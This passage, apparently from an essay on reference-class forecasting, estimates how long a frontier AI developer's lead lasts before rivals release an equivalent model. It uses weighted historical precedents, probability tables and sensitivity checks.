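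Novelty widens the forecast in both directions because unfamiliar events can hurt either the holder or its rivals. A thief might take the model in its first week, or the developer might find a method that nobody else discovers for years. Novelty justifies moving the centre of the forecast only if the forecaster can name a mechanism that favours one direction.

### Signs of a badly chosen class

Four warning signs are fairly easy to check:

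- **The forecaster chose the class after reaching the conclusion.** One protection is to use a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose. The workshop's organisers took their general-purpose technologies from a book on economic history and their megaprojects from an existing database.
- **One case does all the work.** Arkwright's machine has only 10% of the weight in the second mixture above, but it contributes 26 of the 41 months in the mean. Anyone quoting that mean would mostly be quoting one spinning machine.
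- **The durations end at different events.** A list that counts GCHQ's cryptography until its disclosure and a language model until a rival's release is mixing two questions.
- **The weights never vary.** If a forecaster reports 34% without mentioning that equal weights give 67%, readers can't tell how much of the answer is a choice.

### A model forecast

The forecast below is for a frontier model that an American developer has announced, with published benchmark scores, but has not released. As in the scoring rule proposed earlier, the insider advantage starts when staff first use the model and ends when the public gets access to an equivalent one.

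The "none of these" class gets 10% of the weight. The rest is split among the other classes according to their similarity scores, with a class's weight divided by three, rather than two, for each mismatch. Dividing by two would imply roughly a one-in-three chance that the advantage lasts a year, which seems too high because rivals have usually matched frontier models within a year and often within months. The weapons class stays in mainly because a government might order the developer to keep the model secret.

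One adjustment assigns about a tenth of the AI record's weight to the possibility that only this developer has AI that greatly speeds up its research. In that case, the median duration of the advantage is 15 months.

| Component | Weight | Median | Over 6 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI record | 73% | 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 2% |
| AI record with a private speed-up | 8% | 15 months | 76% | 57% | 33% |
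| Weapons and codes | 3% | 35 months | 89% | 79% | 62% |
| Industrial products | 3% | 41 months | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| General-purpose technologies | 3% | 180 months | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| None of these | 10% | 5 months | 45% | 29% | 17% |
| **Forecast** | 100% | About 5 months | **45%** | **24%** | **12%** |

These probabilities measure time from the model's first use. Someone who first hears of the model 1.4 months later, as the public did with Mythos Preview's announcement, already knows that the advantage has lasted that long. Dividing by S(1.4), which is 0.81, raises the three figures to 55%, 30% and 15%.

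Other reasonable choices give noticeably different results:

| Change | Over 6 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45% | 24% | 12% |
| Halve the weight for each mismatch | 54% | 36% | 23% |
| AI record's median is 2 months | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| AI record's median is 8 months | 64% | 43% | 21% |
| AI record only, with no adjustment | 35% | 12.5% | 2% |

The six-month forecast depends mostly on the AI record's median, which comes from very few dated cases. The two-year forecast depends much more on the weight given to the other classes. Tripling the weight on "none of these" would raise the one-year forecast by only about one percentage point.

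A firm release date within the next few weeks would make most of this calculation unnecessary. If the government orders the model withheld, or the developer decides never to release it, the forecast should give less weight to the AI precedents and more to those from weapons and codes. The 8% probability of a private speed-up should fall if a close rival releases a comparable model soon, and rise if the developer's published results keep moving further ahead of its rivals'. If the advantage has lasted six months, the chance that it lasts another six is 54%.

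A model that the developer never announces needs a separate forecast, because nobody could apply the same ending rule without published scores. The forecaster would also have to score the precedents again. Differential cryptanalysis would be a much closer match than weapons as a class, because a company held it, using it revealed nothing, and rivals could copy it without a factory. It stayed secret for about 16 years, though few rivals were looking for it.
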